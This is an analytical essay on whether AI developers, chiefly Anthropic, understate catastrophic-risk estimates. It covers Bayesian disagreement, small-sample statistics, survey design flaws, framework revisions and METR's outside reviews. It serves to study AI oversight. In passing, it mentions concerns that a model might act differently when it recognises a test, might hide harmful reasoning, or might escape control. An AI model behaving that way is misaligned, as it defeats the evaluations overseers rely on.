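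Prior beliefs matter most when evidence is weak. Under Bayes' rule, a person who sees a piece of evidence multiplies their odds of a catastrophe by how many times as likely that evidence is if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Suppose one person starts at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both consider a warning sign ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The first moves to 77% and the second to 1%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points, and the ratio between their odds is still 333. Starting from 0.1%, the sceptic would need evidence about a thousand times as likely under catastrophe to reach even odds. If the two also disagree about how strongly a sign indicates catastrophe, as the sceptics and worried experts often did, the same evidence can move them in different directions.

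## Looking for leniency among a handful of AI developers

Honest people can disagree about AI risk by a factor of a hundred, so a low estimate is weak evidence that a developer has been lenient. Economists who studied banks used a better test, checking whether banks' risk estimates fell when the banks had more to gain from low ones. A researcher could try the same test on AI developers, but there are too few developers to detect much this way.

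### The arithmetic of six developers

Suppose a researcher gives each of six developers two scores. One measures how much the developer would gain from a low risk estimate, and the other how far its published estimate falls below an outside assessor's. Even if the scores are unrelated, they will be correlated to some extent by chance. The usual test converts the correlation r into

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

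where n is the number of developers. With n = 6, t must be above 2.776 or below −2.776 to reach the 5% level. Solving for r gives

r = 2.776 / √(2.776² + 4) = 0.811

| Number of organisations | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 6 | 0.811 |
| 15 | 0.514 |
| 30 | 0.361 |

A correlation of 0.811 would mean that incentives account for 66% of the variance in the estimates, leaving little for differences in method to explain. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would detect it only about one time in six, and the researcher would need about 29 developers for an 80% chance of detecting it. If developers publish only grades, the researcher can rank them but not measure the gaps between them. For the test to detect a correlation, the rankings by incentive and by estimate could then differ by at most two separate swaps of neighbours.

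Plosser and Santos studied only 15 banks, but those banks rated thousands of loans, and their capital changed from quarter to quarter. Ten models from each of six developers would not be 60 independent observations if each developer's incentive hardly changed between models.

Incentives also differ too little between developers, since all are under pressure to release new models. Suppose the correlation would be 0.70 if incentives varied widely. With half the spread in incentives and the same amount of noise, it would be only 0.44. Comparing developers also cannot reveal a bias they all share, however many are compared.

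### Which way the bias should run

A bank can hold less capital if it reports a low probability of default, so economists knew to look for estimates that were too low. An AI developer can gain from a low risk estimate when it wants to release a model, but it can also gain from a high one, because a model capable enough to be dangerous may impress customers and investors.

In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes this and argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. An investor could read the statement as a warning or as a boast. Anthropic also had a legal reason to include it, since shareholders can sue over undisclosed risks.

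If the researcher knew the direction of the bias in advance, a one-sided test would need a correlation of only 0.73. Without that knowledge, the threshold stays at 0.81. If some developers underestimate the risk and others overestimate it, the average bias could be zero even though every estimate is wrong.

Comparisons within one developer are more promising, because its methods and staff stay roughly the same and it may have kept records.

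### Choices that all lower the estimate

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from its models automating research to be very low. Most of its tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several features that could have made the model look less capable:

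- The introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether to rule out a higher safety level.
- The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
- The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%.
- Anthropic followed up with the five people whose first answers implied more risk, and not with the others.
- One of those five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted the person as a "no".

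If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%".

Selective follow-up can lower the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 4 of the 16 think the model qualifies and 12 think it doesn't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is six "yes" answers, three of them mistaken. Following up with only those six people corrects the three mistakes and leaves three "yes" answers. The true number is four, but nobody followed up with the person who said "no" by mistake.

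All of this could have innocent explanations. It is natural to check surprising answers, and METR saw nothing in Anthropic's summaries of the conversations that suggested strong pressure. If each of the five features were independently as likely to raise the result as to lower it, all five would lower it in only one survey in 32. But the features may not be independent, since they come from a single survey, perhaps written by one person. METR was also looking for weaknesses in the case for low risk.

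A fair count must also include choices that raise the estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its grade for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a news report carried by Webull, the company said its arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the more cautious grade because it had become less certain.

To use this test, an investigator would need the results of every test the developer ran and a dated list of its choices, including the options it rejected. For a survey, the investigator would need the answers from before and after any follow-up.

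### Changes just before a release or a share sale

A developer may drop a test because a deadline is close or because it expects a bad result. In a forum comment about Claude Opus 5, Mahajan wrote that Anthropic had skipped uplift studies and other labour-intensive tests for lack of time. The company still judged the model probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, although Opus 5 scored about as well or better on nearly every automated benchmark. It reasoned that Opus 5 was generally weaker and that an early version had done worse on a long biological task. Mahajan agreed with the company's overall conclusions but thought the reasoning deeply flawed.

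Lack of time is a believable reason for dropping a test, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks. Staff who use both models may also notice weaknesses that benchmarks miss. The relevant records are the original test plan, the date the company dropped each test, and the results it had seen by then. It would also help to know whether the company ran the missing studies after the release.

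Changes to a safety framework are easier to date, but they can be so frequent that their timing means little. Anthropic lists new versions that took effect on 24 February, 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. On 85% of the days between the first and last of these dates, a new version had taken effect within the previous 30 days, so a model released on most days in that period would have seemed to follow a convenient revision. An investigator would have to show that the revision made that release easier, and that the people who proposed the change had already seen the model's results.

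### A changed estimate or a changed commitment

Revisions to a framework can also make a developer look more optimistic when its view of the risk hasn't changed. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and it currently puts the chance at 15%. It could avoid adding them in three ways:

| Change | Estimated chance of crossing | Chance that triggers safeguards | Safeguards added? |
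|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 10% | Yes |
| New evidence lowers the estimate | 8% | 10% | No |
| The developer redefines the threshold | 8% | 10% | No |
| The developer weakens its commitment | 15% | 20% | No |

The developer's view of what the model can do changes only with new evidence, not with a new definition. To tell the two apart, the developer can assess the same evidence under both the old and the new wording.

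As GovAI explains, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause and turned some planned protections into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any protections already in place. Anthropic argued that some of the old commitments made sense only if competitors matched them. None of these changes to its commitments required Anthropic to believe that its models were safer. OpenAI was also talking about commitments in 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model.

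Weakening a commitment could even lead companies to estimate risk more honestly. If a company no longer has to pause when its estimate is high, it has less to gain from a low one. Consistent with this, Anthropic's grade for misalignment rose in the next report, but its models had also become more capable, so the rise is weak evidence that incentives changed the grade.

The May revision redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also list an updated threshold for automated AI research. To compare the February and August conclusions on these risks, a reader needs to know how the newer models would have fared under the old thresholds.

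In August, Anthropic also changed some of the estimates themselves. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary from ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. The earlier estimate had been too low, apparently because nobody had noticed the gap. An investigator who saw only the correction could easily mistake an honest error for leniency.

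### Drafts and published conclusions

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its threshold for dramatic acceleration requires roughly a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using the private data, METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

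The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. If an estimate of 1.9 has a 95% range from 1.4 to 2.6, there is about a 37% chance that the true value is above 2. A reader told only "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably assume a much smaller chance.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

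A low estimate here can be explained without self-interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These outsiders had no model to release, yet they expected less acceleration than Anthropic reported.

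A company may shorten a draft for readability or remove details that would help competitors. To check whether it changed a draft for these reasons, an investigator would need dated drafts, the reason for each change and a list of redactions. METR's later assessment of Anthropic partly meets this need with a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgment. Disclosure laws don't require companies to publish their drafts, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the material.

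### The same standard for rivals

A developer that is lenient towards its own models may be stricter with other companies' models. To test this, it could assess one of its own models and a rival's by the same written standard. Differences in method would largely cancel out, but the models might differ in true risk, so an outside assessor would also have to rate both.

| | Developer's own model | Rival's model | Own divided by rival's |
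|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate | 2% | 6% | 0.33 |
| Outside assessor's estimate | 3% | 4.5% | 0.67 |

The developer and the assessor both think the rival's model is riskier, but the developer's ratio of its own model's risk to the rival's is half the assessor's. In the log equation, this is a shift of −0.69 in favour of the developer's own model.

Outside assessors have begun to provide their half of this comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies would still have to rate one another. In its February risk report, Anthropic considered what the industry-wide risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own, so the report doesn't show whether Anthropic judges rivals more harshly than itself.

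A developer may be justified in estimating a higher risk for a rival's model than for its own, because it knows its own safeguards and can only guess at the rival's. It may also be better at getting strong performance from its own model, which would raise its estimate for that model instead. To judge whether the difference is legitimate, an investigator would need both sets of test results, a record of how much effort went into each, and a statement of what the developer knew about the safeguards.

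### Where METR and Anthropic differed

Outside reviews are the best public evidence on whether one developer's estimates are too low. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's, beginning with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the same risk for Claude Opus 4.6.

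| Anthropic's assessment | Risk level METR accepted | METR's main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Very low | Opus 4 might reason about harmful goals without obvious signs |
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Very low but not negligible | The model might behave differently when it recognises a test; little evidence limits what it can do on its own |
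| Automated research (February 2026) | Very low | The survey is weak evidence; AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it |
| Automated research (August 2026) | Low | Models may have already crossed the early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk each time but disagreed about how well Anthropic had supported its conclusion. They disagreed most about the support for the February assessment of automated research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating research.

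An estimate can therefore be correct and still be lower than the developer's evidence supports. When Anthropic released the model, it did not yet have the months of public experience to draw on. It did have some reassuring evidence that it left out of the report, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR did not consider this sufficient either.

The reviews also changed the reports. METR's draft review of the 2025 sabotage report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final review listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised its text. A reader who sees only the final report and review can't tell how optimistic the first draft was. For the February 2026 report, METR published one review of the original text and another that took account of expected corrections, including one to the miscounted survey answer.

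Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish. It could veto the review of the February research assessment, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a similar veto and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could then edit the text before METR approved it.

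Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its oversight trust to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time.

### Remedies that need no proof of motive

Like the output floor for banks, some remedies work whether a low estimate comes from self-interest, sincere optimism or an unusual method.

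A developer could commit to its methods by publishing its tests, thresholds and decision rules before it sees the results. It could also predict which tasks a model will fail. METR criticised the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 for containing few predictions that anyone could prove wrong. But tests go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's did before it turned to the survey, so developers need to be able to replace them. A developer that replaces a test could report the results of both the old and the new one for a while, so that readers can see what difference the change made.

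Developers could also report safety margins separately, as banks do with the margin of conservatism. Anthropic came close to this in August when it explained that its arguments supported a risk grade of "very low" but that it chose "low" because of uncertainty. If it had published only the final grade, a rival with the same evidence and no margin would have looked more optimistic about the risk.

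A second team's estimate is useful even when nobody knows which team is right. If one team puts a risk at 0.1% and the other at 1%, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 3.2 or more. In 2025, Anthropic had an internal team and METR review its sabotage report. The team that wrote the report largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and published the report and both reviews without waiting for consensus.

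Averaging two teams' estimates reduces error much less when the teams rely on the same information. If their errors are equally large, averaging reduces the typical error by 29% when the errors are independent, but by only 5% when they have a correlation of 0.8. If the second team sees only what the developer chooses to share, the correlation may be closer to 0.8 than to zero.

When two credible estimates disagree, a developer could act on the higher one by default. Anthropic did something similar in August, when, according to Webull, it began acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The case for this default is that adding unnecessary safeguards does much less damage than leaving out necessary ones. If safeguards cost $10 million and the harm they would prevent is $1 billion, adding them is worthwhile whenever the higher estimate has more than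 a 1% chance of being right.

The objection is that such a default rewards exaggeration. A reviewer who wants to stop a release, or a rival who wants to delay one, only has to submit a high figure. Even honest errors push the highest estimate up as more people contribute. Suppose the true risk is 1% and each assessor is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction:

| Number of assessors | Typical highest estimate |
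|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 5.4% |

The default can also penalise developers for being open about their uncertainty. A developer that publishes a range from 0.1% to 5% might have to act on 5%, while one with the same evidence that publishes only "1%" would act on 1%. The first developer would learn to hide its uncertainty, and perhaps to avoid asking for a second opinion.

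These problems are reasons to restrict who can trigger the default and what counts as credible. A regulator could choose a fixed number of assessors before the tests begin, require them to publish their reasons, and score their forecasts on questions it can check later. This would discourage exaggeration, though less so for catastrophic risks, because nobody may ever be able to score those estimates. To protect candour, the regulator could assign a wide range to any developer that doesn't provide one, so that developers would gain nothing by leaving out their uncertainty.
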